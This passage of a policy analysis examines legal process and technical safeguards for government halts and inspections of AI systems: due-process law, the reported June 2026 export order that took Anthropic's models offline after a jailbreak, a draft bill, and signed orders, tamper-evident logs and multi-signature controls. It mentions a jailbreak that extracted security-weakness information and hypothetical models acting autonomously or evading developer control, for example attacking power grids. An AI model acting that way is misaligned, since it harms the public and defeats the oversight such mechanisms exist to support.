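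At each step, someone has to make a new decision based on what the previous step revealed. By contrast, one judge approved all three stages of the geofence warrant at the start, and the police chose whom to examine more closely.

A company that trains models in its own data centre would fit the scheme less well. It has not shared its usage totals with a provider, so the government could not rely on the third-party doctrine to get them. It would also be the only party able to object to a subpoena or alter the logs. For these companies, Congress could add scheduled inspections of the totals and logs under *Camara* warrants, whether or not anyone had noticed something odd.

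## What legal process should allow a shutdown?

A regulator investigating an unexplained workload can usually wait for the customer's reply before going to a judge, but an official who wants to stop an AI system may not have that time. If the system is breaking into a power grid, the attack will continue while the official gives notice and waits for a hearing. If the official has misread the evidence, though, a halt could cut off thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the problem.

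### How a halt differs from a tap

A court can keep recordings from an unlawful wiretap out of a trial, but there is no similar remedy for an unlawful shutdown. By the time a judge orders a company to switch a system back on, a hospital that relies on it may already have gone a morning without working software.

The losses from a shutdown depend on what is stopped. Developers regularly save copies of a model while training it, so an interrupted training run can usually resume from the last copy, and the developer loses some computing time. Stopping a finished model does more damage because everyone who relies on it loses access to it at once.

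The Constitution's rules on searches have little to say about this. The more relevant rule is in the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped before giving him a hearing. It ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough. To decide how much process someone should get, and when, courts now weigh:

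- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards

In a shutdown, the developer's loss, the risk of official error and the government's interest can all be large. A leading developer might lose millions of dollars a day. Officials could easily make a mistake, because in the first hours it may be unclear whether an AI system is acting on its own or a criminal is directing it. The government may be trying to prevent deaths.

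Courts have long let officials act before a hearing in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy spoiled food without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop work at a dangerous coal mine. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. But the later hearing has to be prompt. In 1979 the Court ruled against New York for suspending a racehorse trainer without guaranteeing him a prompt hearing. So halting an AI system before a hearing is probably constitutional in a real emergency, as long as the company can contest the order soon afterwards.

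The system's customers probably have no right to a hearing. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home could not demand a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though many would have to move. The government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. Customers of a halted model would be in much the same position, so unless Congress gave them a right to be heard, a judge might hear only from the government and the developer.

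A developer or its users could also argue that a halt violates the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor who wants to block a film must go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court must rule quickly.

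The free speech argument against a shutdown is weak if the system is attacking a power grid, because the government wants to stop what the system is doing. It is stronger if officials object to what a model can tell people, though national security can still prevail. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but Congress had written that law and had given the company about nine months to sell.

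### Emergency powers that already exist

American law already lets officials or judges freeze activity at short notice in other fields. The table includes the *temporary restraining order*, which a judge uses to keep things as they are until both sides can argue their case, and the power of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to stop trading in a company's shares.

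| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Time limit | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary restraining order without notice** | A federal judge | Sworn facts showing immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can respond | 14 days, which the judge can extend once for the same period | Before the order, and again if the other side asks |
| **SEC trading suspension** | The SEC | Its opinion that investors and the public interest need it | Ten business days | A court, if somebody affected appeals |
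| **Section 706 of the Communications Act, for radio** | The President | A proclaimed war, disaster or other national emergency, and a national security need | None | None built in |
| **SOP 303, for mobile service** | State or federal homeland security officials | Answers to a federal centre's questions about why the shutdown is necessary | Until officials decide the need has passed | None in the published parts |
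| **California's law on cutting communications** | A judge, or officials first if there is immediate danger of death | Serious and immediate danger, and a link to unlawful activity | No longer than the danger requires | Before the shutdown, or after an application that officials must normally make within six hours |

The SEC can suspend trading in a stock very quickly, but each order lasts only ten days. It once kept trading in a Canadian company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the SEC could not keep renewing an order based on the same facts. A law on AI halts would need a similar rule on renewals, or officials could get around its time limit by reissuing the order.

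Section 706 gives the President the most power and the fewest limits. For wired networks, which include most of the internet's cables, the grounds are narrower, because there must be a war or a threat of one. The section might let the President cut a data centre's connections, but it doesn't mention the computing inside.

Officials drew up SOP 303 after the London bombings of July 2005, which had led New York's authorities to cut mobile service in road tunnels for fear that someone might set off a bomb by phone. The federal centre checks that a request is genuine, passes it to the carriers, and later handles the request to restore service. EPIC sued to see the procedure, but in 2015 a federal appeals court largely sided with the government, which has published only part of the document.

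California wrote its law after a shutdown that was wrongful, or at least very questionable. In August 2011, San Francisco's regional rail operator, BART, cut mobile service in several stations to disrupt a protest. It acted on its own authority, without using SOP 303. Passengers who had no interest in the protest also lost service, including the ability to call for help.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

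The US government has already halted leading AI models once, through the export order that helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act. In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of Mythos 5. Within days the government learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Amazon researchers had found that Fable 5 could give users information about security weaknesses when they directed it at websites.

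On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes.

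Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said this was the only way to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. As a result, American customers also lost access, although the order did not mention them.

Anthropic could obey the order without a legally required shutdown mechanism because it ran the models itself and could switch them off. But it had no precise way to suspend only some users, so the shutdown went much further than the order required. A law requiring companies to be able to suspend particular groups of users might have let Americans keep their access, although it would also have made such orders easier to issue.

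There is also no report that officials went to a judge first. Court review afterward would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional.

The department lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Courts can act faster. In 1971 the Supreme Court issued its final ruling on whether newspapers could print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, 15 days after the government first asked for a court order.

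The public evidence does not settle whether this halt was wrongful. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom the Cato Institute quotes from the Wall Street Journal, thought the information Fable 5 gave was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Anthropic called the order "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could stop every developer from releasing new models. But if the government really believed foreign hackers could misuse the model, it had a reason not to leave it running during weeks of argument.

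Rozenshtein, the law professor, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but in a statement reported by S&P Global, it asked for a process in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Before the models went offline, nobody outside the government had to ask how serious the jailbreak was, whether Anthropic could fix it, or what would happen to American users. A judge reading an application on June 12 could have asked those questions.

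The personality conflicts came partly from Anthropic's existing court fight with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement about military use of its models. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case, holding that it had acted reasonably, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear that case.

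Those rulings show how long a company might wait for a clear answer if judges review a decision only after officials have acted. They also give developers a concrete reason to fear that officials with the power to halt models would use it against a company they dislike. They do not prove that the June order was retaliation, because they concern a different department and a different law.

### A licensing system without published rules

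Shortly before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that it could hardly have created one, because the president would have needed a statute, either an existing one or a new one from Congress. The export law already gave officials a statute to use against particular models.

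Later in June the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had done no preparation and hired no experts, and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called this a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers need permission in practice although no law requires it. The administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had not published it. Conner pointed out that outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a participating company can still share its models with other governments.

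A developer that declines to take part knows what happened to Anthropic. The government doesn't need to give a formal order if a company expects one, and a court can't easily review a request that the company has agreed to. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, expects the government to write more rules on model releases. The Atlantic Council would welcome quick executive measures but wants Congress to pass a law that also binds the next administration.

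### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that would require a judge to decide before the government could block a model. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and a company spokesperson confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

To halt an AI model under the bill described in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A single court in Washington could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.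 The draft still has blanks for some of the penalties and time limits.

Independent evaluators would examine the largest developers' models every 180 days. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. One who finished on a Friday evening could therefore lawfully wait until Monday evening, and the department would still have to prepare its case after that.

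*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the critics' case against the bill. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome inspections.

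Calvin's objection is correct, and Congress could answer it by adding a sentence. The rule on deference is a harder choice. A judge who just trusts the department adds little protection, and after June, Anthropic understandably would not want one. But few judges know much about AI, and one who has to work out every technical question from scratch may take days. The court could appoint its own experts in advance, so that the judge can consult someone who works for neither side.

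*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He wanted a court to act quickly, but thought such a large power needed protection against abuse. He also accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever meets it.

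Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that Cimino's own example counts against his argument. Under the federal workplace safety law, the Secretary of Labor can ask a judge to stop dangerous work without first notifying the employer, though such an order lasts at most five days. Mowshowitz wants the government to shut down a dangerous model first and argue about it later, since some AI disasters may be irreversible. He agrees that the June order was a terrible way to do this and would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge.

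It is also unclear whether the draft would prevent another order like the one in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, officials who expected to lose in court could send another export letter instead. A law that sets a process for halting models would need to specify whether officials may still use other laws to halt them.

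### One emergency, three processes

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, officials at CISA conclude that a widely used AI model is breaking into the control systems of several electricity companies. They think it may be acting on its own, and they want the whole model shut down. The developer believes that a criminal is directing it through stolen accounts and that closing those accounts will be enough.

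The law could require a judge to approve a shutdown first, let officials order one if they go to a judge within a fixed time afterward, or let them order one and leave the company to appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act and New Clause 12 both take the last approach. The timeline assumes three hours for lawyers to prepare sworn evidence, an hour for a judge to decide, and 15 minutes for the developer to stop the model. The six-hour deadline comes from California's law.

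| Time | Judge first | Judge within a fixed time | Executive order, later appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saturday, 3:15 a.m.** | Lawyers are preparing the application | The official orders a halt | The official orders a halt |
| **3:30 a.m.** | The model is still running | The model stops | The model stops |
| **6 a.m.** | **A judge first looks** | **A judge first looks** | No independent body is involved |
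| **7 a.m.** | The judge approves or refuses | The judge continues or ends the halt | The halt continues |
| **7:15 a.m.** | The model stops, if the judge approved | | |
| **9:30 a.m.** | | The halt would end if nobody had applied to a judge | |
| **Monday, 9 a.m.** | | | The company asks a court to suspend the order |
| **Wednesday, noon** | | | **A judge first looks** |

Requiring a judge's approval first lets the attack continue for nearly four more hours if the officials are right, but keeps the model running if they are wrong and the judge notices. The same mistake leaves customers without the model for about three and a half hours under the fixed-time rule, and for more than four days with a later appeal. The June order lasted much longer.

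The first two processes differ mainly in whether the model keeps running while the judge reads the papers. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the better process is the one with the lower expected damage. If an hour of the attack would do damage *D*, an hour's needless halt would do damage *H*, and the chance that the officials are right is *p*, stopping first is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. At even odds, this means the attack must do more damage per hour than a needless halt. If the chance that the officials are right is one in ten, it must do more than nine times as much.

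This is a simplification. An attack that spreads may do most of its damage in the first hour, which strengthens the case for halting the model before a judge reviews the decision. A halt can also kill people if hospitals or emergency services depend on the model. The judge may not catch a mistaken request. Judges very rarely refuse wiretap requests, and a judge told before dawn that the power grid is under attack will probably sign the order. Having to swear to the facts in writing may restrain officials more than the judge does.

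An executive order with a later appeal is harder to defend than the fixed-time rule, because it stops the model no sooner and leaves a wrongful halt in place for longer. Lawyers can write the court application while engineers fight the attack, and the FISA court already handles secret evidence, so neither short staffing during a crisis nor secrecy is a strong objection to the fixed-time rule. A more serious danger is that a late filing could allow a dangerous system to restart. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge extend the halt for a few hours by phone.

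Preparation could also make the judge-first process much faster. In a 2013 drink-driving case, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that some judges in Kansas had received warrant requests by email and returned them signed in less than 15 minutes. A shutdown is far more complicated than a blood test, but a duty judge with standard forms and an expert to call might need one hour, compared with four for an unprepared court.

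Officials will not always be in such a hurry. If a developer plans to release a dangerous model in three weeks, a judge has time to hear both sides, and there is no good reason not to. Anthropic's draft suits that case reasonably well, while Mowshowitz's argument is stronger once a model is already doing harm. The same law could require a judge's approval before officials block a release, but let them act first during an attack, subject to a judge's decision within a day. The June order fell somewhere between these cases, because Fable 5 was already public but nobody had reported an attack with it. Even if the government was right to act that evening, a judge could have examined the order the next morning.

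### When officials fail to act

A developer that loses four days' revenue to a halt has lawyers and an obvious reason to sue. People who suffer because an official hesitated may never find out that anyone considered a halt, and American law generally bars damages claims over officials' discretionary decisions. If judges review the halts that officials order but not the ones they decide against, officials will learn that waiting is safer for them.

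Under an unusual provision of the workplace safety law, if the Secretary of Labor "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to ask a judge to stop dangerous work, a worker who may be injured can ask a court to make the Secretary do so. A lawsuit would be too slow for the Saturday attack. It could work for a danger that builds over weeks, if the law gave the right to sue to someone who would know about the danger, such as an evaluator whose warning the department had ignored.

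For faster emergencies, officials who reject a recommendation to halt could be required to explain why in writing within a day and send the explanation to the judge who reviews halts. The judge could not undo the delay, but would see both wrongful halts and wrongful delays and could tell Congress if one was much more common. A judge can also cause a wrongful delay by refusing a sound application, so the government should be able to appeal a refusal to a higher court within hours, just as a company should be able to challenge a halt.

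## Which safeguards would tie the ability to its lawful use?

A judge on call can approve a halt within an hour, but the order still has to reach an engineer at the provider, who has to know it is genuine. If a criminal can forge the order, or the engineer can act without one, even a good legal process will not prevent misuse. Past failures suggest which safeguards could help.

| What went wrong | The most direct remedy |
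|---|---|
| Phone company employees in the FBI's office handed over records without legal process | Staff who work apart from the agency, and a second person to approve |
| Criminals sent companies forged police requests and court orders | Digital signatures on orders |
| Intruders in Greece tapped phones and hid the evidence on the switch | Logs with copies outside the provider |
| The president's lawyers approved surveillance, and most carriers accepted their word | A separate body to decide, and legal protection for companies that refuse |
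| Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey an order and shut off its models for everyone | Narrow orders, precise tools and drills |
| An FBI tool left searches out of the official count | Automatic counting |
| One California judge approved several times as many wiretaps as any other | Public figures that show unusual courts |

### Activation by the provider's staff

The FCC's 1999 rules require a carrier's employees to know about and take part in each interception, so a switch that automatically carried out every incoming order would probably violate the rules. A similar rule for compute providers would prevent officials from inspecting or halting computing without the company's knowledge.

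Employees add little protection if they believe anyone who claims to be the police. According to 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop*, a man allegedly obtained someone's phone data by impersonating an officer, even though his email address was clearly not a government one. Employees can also grow too close to the officials they deal with, as they did in the FBI's office. A law for compute providers could require these employees to work on the provider's premises and take no pay from the agency that sends the orders.

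Two-person approval makes it harder for a single corrupt or careless employee to misuse the tool. The tool could require approval from both a lawyer, who checks the order, and an engineer, who enters the command. The weakness is that each may rely on the other, as some FBI staff did with the exigent letters.

Giving the two people different things to check makes this less likely, but it may not help if both fear the same manager. So when a company trains models in its own data centre, the second person should come from outside the company, perhaps from an auditing firm.

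### Checking that an order is real

In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked police email accounts to send technology companies fake subpoenas and emergency requests for customer data, Krebs on Security (2024) reported. The following year, the internet provider Charter received a forged emergency email in the name of a Florida police officer. Within minutes it handed over a customer's name, home address and phone numbers, according to Jacobs, in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*. TechSpot reported that a member of the group responsible claimed it had made as many as 500 such requests.

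A *digital signature* would let a provider check an order without having to recognise a judge's handwriting or trust an email address. It works in three steps:

1. The court creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When a judge approves an order, the court's software reduces the text to a short fingerprint, called a *hash*, and uses the private key to sign it.
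3. The provider's software computes the hash of the order it received and uses the public key to check the signature.

If anyone changes a word of the order, the hash changes and the check fails. The check takes a fraction of a second, so even an emergency doesn't justify skipping it.

Senator Ron Wyden and two colleagues proposed digital signatures for American court orders in the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021*, which did not become law. The bill would have covered wiretap orders, orders enforcing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), and All Writs Act orders like the one Apple received. A free government service would have let judges sign at any hour, including from home, which would help if AI computing had to be halted at 3 a.m.

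According to the bill, CISA subpoenas are already invalid without a digital signature. The AI Kill Switch Act would amend the statute that contains this requirement and have the Secretary act through CISA's director, but it does not require a signature on a shutdown order. A company might therefore have firmer grounds to reject an unsigned subpoena than an unsigned order to turn off its most important model.

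Signatures don't protect against theft of the private key, because a thief who has it can produce orders that pass every check. The 2021 bill would have required each federal court to have a written plan for lost or stolen keys. Providers could also phone the court about unusual orders, using a number they already have. The group that fooled Charter kept a video of a call in which a technology company's employee tried to verify a fake subpoena.

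### Separate bodies for rules, decisions and audits

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one Secretary would write the rules, give the orders, check compliance and hear the first appeal, so a single misunderstanding of how a model worked could affect all four.

Congress could divide the work among three bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the government, could decide what inspection capability is required. Because it would never use the inspection tool itself, it would have less reason to demand more access than the law requires. A court could decide on each use, before or soon after it begins, and an inspector general could then audit the results.

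The auditor would need to compare the court's orders, the provider's record of activations and the agency's record of what it received. The software missing at Vodafone would have made it possible to compare the first two. If the agency had received more than the order allowed, the auditor could ask the provider and the agency why.

An audit ended the FBI's use of exigent letters, but Congress had to order it. Regular audits, with some at random times, would probably find such a practice sooner. They would be much less useful if the same official could dismiss the auditor, the standard-setter and the person who orders halts. But dividing these roles among separate bodies lets each blame the others when a tool fails, so the law should make one of them responsible for testing the whole system.

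### Narrow orders that expire

An order should name the model or workload, the action the provider must take, and the date when permission ends. Such a narrow order works only if the provider has built a tool that can limit the action to that model or workload, as Anthropic's shutdown showed.

The U.S. House bill would at least make the Secretary consider requiring such tools. The options include slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital might then keep using an older model during a halt.

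For inspections, the software could close access on the end date unless it had received a new signed order, so nobody would have to remember to cancel an old permission. But officials would still have any data they had already copied, so the order should also set a deadline for deleting it. Renewals can also become routine, as the 330-day federal wiretap suggests. Automatic expiry is riskier for a halt, because a dangerous model could restart if a court was late with its decision. The software should warn the judge and the provider well before a halt expires.

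Making each use of a power consume money, staff time or some other limited resource can also keep that power narrow. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes this limit for police access to locked devices, so that police could not use the system for mass surveillance. It also requires proof of authorisation, but treats that proof as insufficient on its own.

The high cost of a wiretap already limits its use, but a software inspection might cost almost nothing. Congress could instead cap how many inspections a provider's tool can run at once, whereas CALEA's capacity rules set only a minimum. A cap would restrain officials better than intruders, who might be able to change it. The law would also need a way to raise the cap in a real crisis.

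### Notice and public figures

Wiretap law requires notice to the people named in an order, but no similar requirement applies when the government obtains emails, location data or browsing records, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden, Daines, Booker and Lee Reintroduce Bill to Create Transparency* (2026). The bill would require such notice and make courts eventually unseal their orders. Police would also have to tell the court if they searched the wrong person or if a provider disclosed more than the order allowed. Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is leading the companion bill in the House.

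Secrecy orders can prevent notice of an inspection. During an investigation of events after the 2020 election, special counsel Jack Smith obtained orders that stopped phone companies from telling several Republican lawmakers that he had sought their records, as Caldwell (2026) describes in *Spy Reform Bill Would Crack Down on ‘Arctic Frost’ Practice*. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has complained that many supposedly temporary seals become permanent because nobody lifts them. Notice of an inspection should therefore go out automatically on a set date, unless a judge signs a new order explaining why it must wait.

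A customer who receives notice learns about one inspection, but public figures can show how often officials use the power. Those figures are reliable only if the counting is accurate, as the FBI's experience with its filtering tool showed. A provider's tool could count every activation automatically, and the court could publish the total alongside the number of applications that judges refused, narrowed or sent back.

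Inspection figures are unusually hard to keep anonymous in AI computing because there are so few leading developers. If a quarterly report listed one deep inspection of a very large training run, people in the industry might guess whose it was. The court could delay publishing the figures or combine several quarters, but either would make them less useful.

### Compensation and the right to refuse

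A later court ruling can end a wrongful halt, but it cannot restore the revenue a developer has lost. Compensation could replace that revenue, and it would also give an agency a reason to check its evidence before acting. The AI Kill Switch Act does not provide for compensation.

If an agency had to compensate companies for its mistakes from its own budget, officials might hesitate in a real emergency. Congress could have a general government fund pay instead and require each award to be published, so that mistakes would cause the agency some embarrassment without taking money from its other work. A court would have to set the amount, since companies have a reason to exaggerate their losses. A developer whose carelessness caused the emergency should probably get nothing, though its customers might still deserve compensation.

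Legal protection for refusals would correct the incentives carriers had after 2001, when they could obey doubtful requests and later receive immunity. A company should face no penalty for refusing an order that lacks a valid signature, has expired, leaves out something the law requires, or comes from an official without the power to give it. It should also lose its protection from lawsuits if it obeys an order with such an obvious defect. Under this rule, a carrier could have safely refused the letter approved by the White House counsel instead of the Attorney General.

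The AI Kill Switch Act has no such protection. It requires the Secretary to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply when setting a fine, but this does not clearly help a company that had good reason not to comply.

A developer could misuse the protection by refusing an order over a misspelled name to keep a profitable model running. The developer should therefore have to report its refusal to a duty judge immediately, and the protection should end once the judge confirms or corrects the order. If the developer only disagrees with the evidence, it should obey and then appeal.

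The cost of a legal challenge could still discourage a company from objecting. Wyden's transparency bill would make the government pay the legal costs of anyone who successfully challenges a sealing order. The same rule could apply to a compute provider that successfully challenges an inspection or a halt.

### Drills

Without drills, a provider may discover during an emergency that its only tool shuts down everything, or that the one person who knows how to use it is unavailable. Sobel's clause would require drills, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not.

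A useful drill would begin with a signed order arriving at an inconvenient hour. Staff would verify it, stop a harmless test workload and restart it, while an observer timed them and checked that other customers' work kept running. Some drills should use forged orders, because staff who practise only with valid ones may learn to approve whatever arrives.

Drills can cause accidents, and each one briefly opens the access that intruders want. Running them on test workloads limits the damage but leaves some doubt about whether the tool would work on a model spread across tens of thousands of chips. An occasional full test during planned maintenance could resolve that doubt.

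### Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed

A log built as a *hash chain* makes later changes visible. Suppose the first entry records that an inspection began at 9 a.m. under order 17. The software hashes that entry and stores the hash in the second entry. It then hashes the second entry, including the first hash, and stores the result in the third. If somebody changes the order number in the first entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the second.

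An intruder with full control could recalculate every hash and produce a new, consistent chain. The provider should therefore send the latest hash to the court and the auditor every few minutes. Their copies would not match the altered log, so the intruder would have to break into all three organisations to hide the change. The hash reveals nothing useful about the entries, so the copies do not create another list of targets to steal.

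A hash chain cannot help if an intruder uses the tool without creating an entry. One solution is to make the tool unusable without a log entry. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes "transparent decryption", which divides the key that unlocks a person's data among several trustees. In practice, the trustees are automatic programs, perhaps run by charities or foundations, and each uses its part of the key only after the request appears in the log. Nobody can then decrypt the data secretly unless enough trustees break the rules.

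A customer could encrypt detailed records of its computing in this way and leave them with the provider. Officials could not open them without leaving a trace. This would protect the records but not an unencrypted copy elsewhere in the data centre.

### Publishing secret orders without revealing them

The public cannot check a secret order, and the person it concerns may not know it exists. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that publishes evidence of each order immediately and reveals the order later.

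The system uses *cryptographic commitments*. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox. Once someone puts a message inside, nobody else can read it and nobody can change it, but the person with the key can later open the box in front of witnesses.

A simple commitment is the hash of an order combined with a long random number. The random number matters because there are few leading AI developers, and without it one of them could write out a likely order against itself, compute the hash and look for a match.

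For an inspection of a compute provider's customer, the system could work like this:

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, a record that people can add to but not edit. The judge also posts the date when secrecy ends.
2. The agency sends its request to the provider and posts a commitment to the request. It adds a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation showing that the request matches the judge's order without revealing either.
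3. The provider supplies the data and posts a commitment and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When secrecy ends, the judge publishes the order and the random number. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that this is the order from step 1.

If the judge forgets step 4, the public can see that the date has passed and ask for the order. The ledger could also expose forgeries. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order.

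The same design can add up figures from many courts without any court revealing its own. Suppose one judge has issued seven orders and another has issued four. The first splits seven into 52, −31 and −14, and sends one number to each of three higher courts. The second does the same with four, splitting it into −20, 45 and −21. Each higher court adds the two numbers it received, and their results of 32, 14 and −35 sum to the correct total, 11. None of the three can work out either judge's figure from its own numbers. The full design uses the twelve regional federal appeals courts instead of three, and tests by Frankle and colleagues suggested that it could serve a system of about 900 federal judges.

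It can also show, for example, how many judges have issued more than ten orders against one company. A similar count might have drawn attention to the judge in Riverside County before a newspaper did.

The main weakness is that the agency and the company could agree to post nothing. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot prevent this. They rely on a judge to ask for the ledger records if the data becomes evidence in a trial, but an agency that inspects AI computing to prevent an accident may never go to trial, so an auditor would have to look for missing entries. The design also depends on courts to post their orders honestly. If a court handled very few such cases, posting even a commitment that reveals nothing about its contents could warn a developer, so the court might post at fixed intervals and include dummy entries.

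### Three signatures out of five

If one official holds the only key that authorises a halt, anyone who steals that key can authorise one. Requiring signatures from several keyholders makes misuse harder, but a lawful order may then fail because one of them cannot be reached. Accepting signatures from any three of five keyholders reduces both problems.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a computer can enforce such a rule. The computer hashes the instruction and checks each signature against a list of authorised holders. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each holder only once. It accepts the instruction when it has found three valid signatures.

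Suppose the five holders are a judge, the provider, CISA, a technical regulator and an independent auditor. As an illustration, assume a 5 percent chance that a thief or corrupt insider controls any given key, and a 10 percent chance that any given holder is unreachable when a lawful order arrives. Assume also that each key and each holder is independent of the others. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the chance that somebody controls at least three is:

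10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

A lawful order fails if at least three holders are unreachable:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86 percent

With a single key holder, the chances would be 5 percent and 10 percent. The table gives the chances for other thresholds, using the same illustrative figures.

| Signatures needed from five holders | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that a lawful order fails |
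|---|---|---|
| **One** | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| **Two** | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| **Three** | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| **Four** | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| **Five** | 0.00003% | 41% |

The right number of signatures depends on the action. *Technical Options* suggests requiring more for larger changes. By the same reasoning, two signatures might be enough to slow one model for an hour, while shutting down a data centre might need four.

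These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of each other. Suppose CISA, the regulator and the auditor all answer to the same minister, who can make all three sign or refuse. If the minister has a 5 percent chance of abusing this power, so does the whole system, which is about 43 times the figure in the table. The other two holders make no difference, because they can neither reach three signatures by themselves nor stop the three who can. If one network failure can cut off the same three holders, the system is also no more reliable than a single person.

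If even two holders are under common control, the chance of misuse rises to about 0.7 percent. Holders should therefore have different employers, funding sources and computer systems. A shared flaw in their signing devices could defeat all these separations at once.

The example also lets three holders approve a halt without the judge. If the law requires a judge's approval, the rule should be the judge plus any two of the other four. That lowers the chance of misuse to 0.07 percent, but a lawful order now fails about 10 percent of the time, almost always because the judge is unreachable. A rota of duty judges would solve this, though each extra judge adds a key that could be stolen.

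### Several signatures on a chip

A compute provider could add a signature check to its control software, but an intruder who took over that software might remove the check. Some researchers want to build the check into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computing. When a licence runs out, the chip slows or stops until it gets another.

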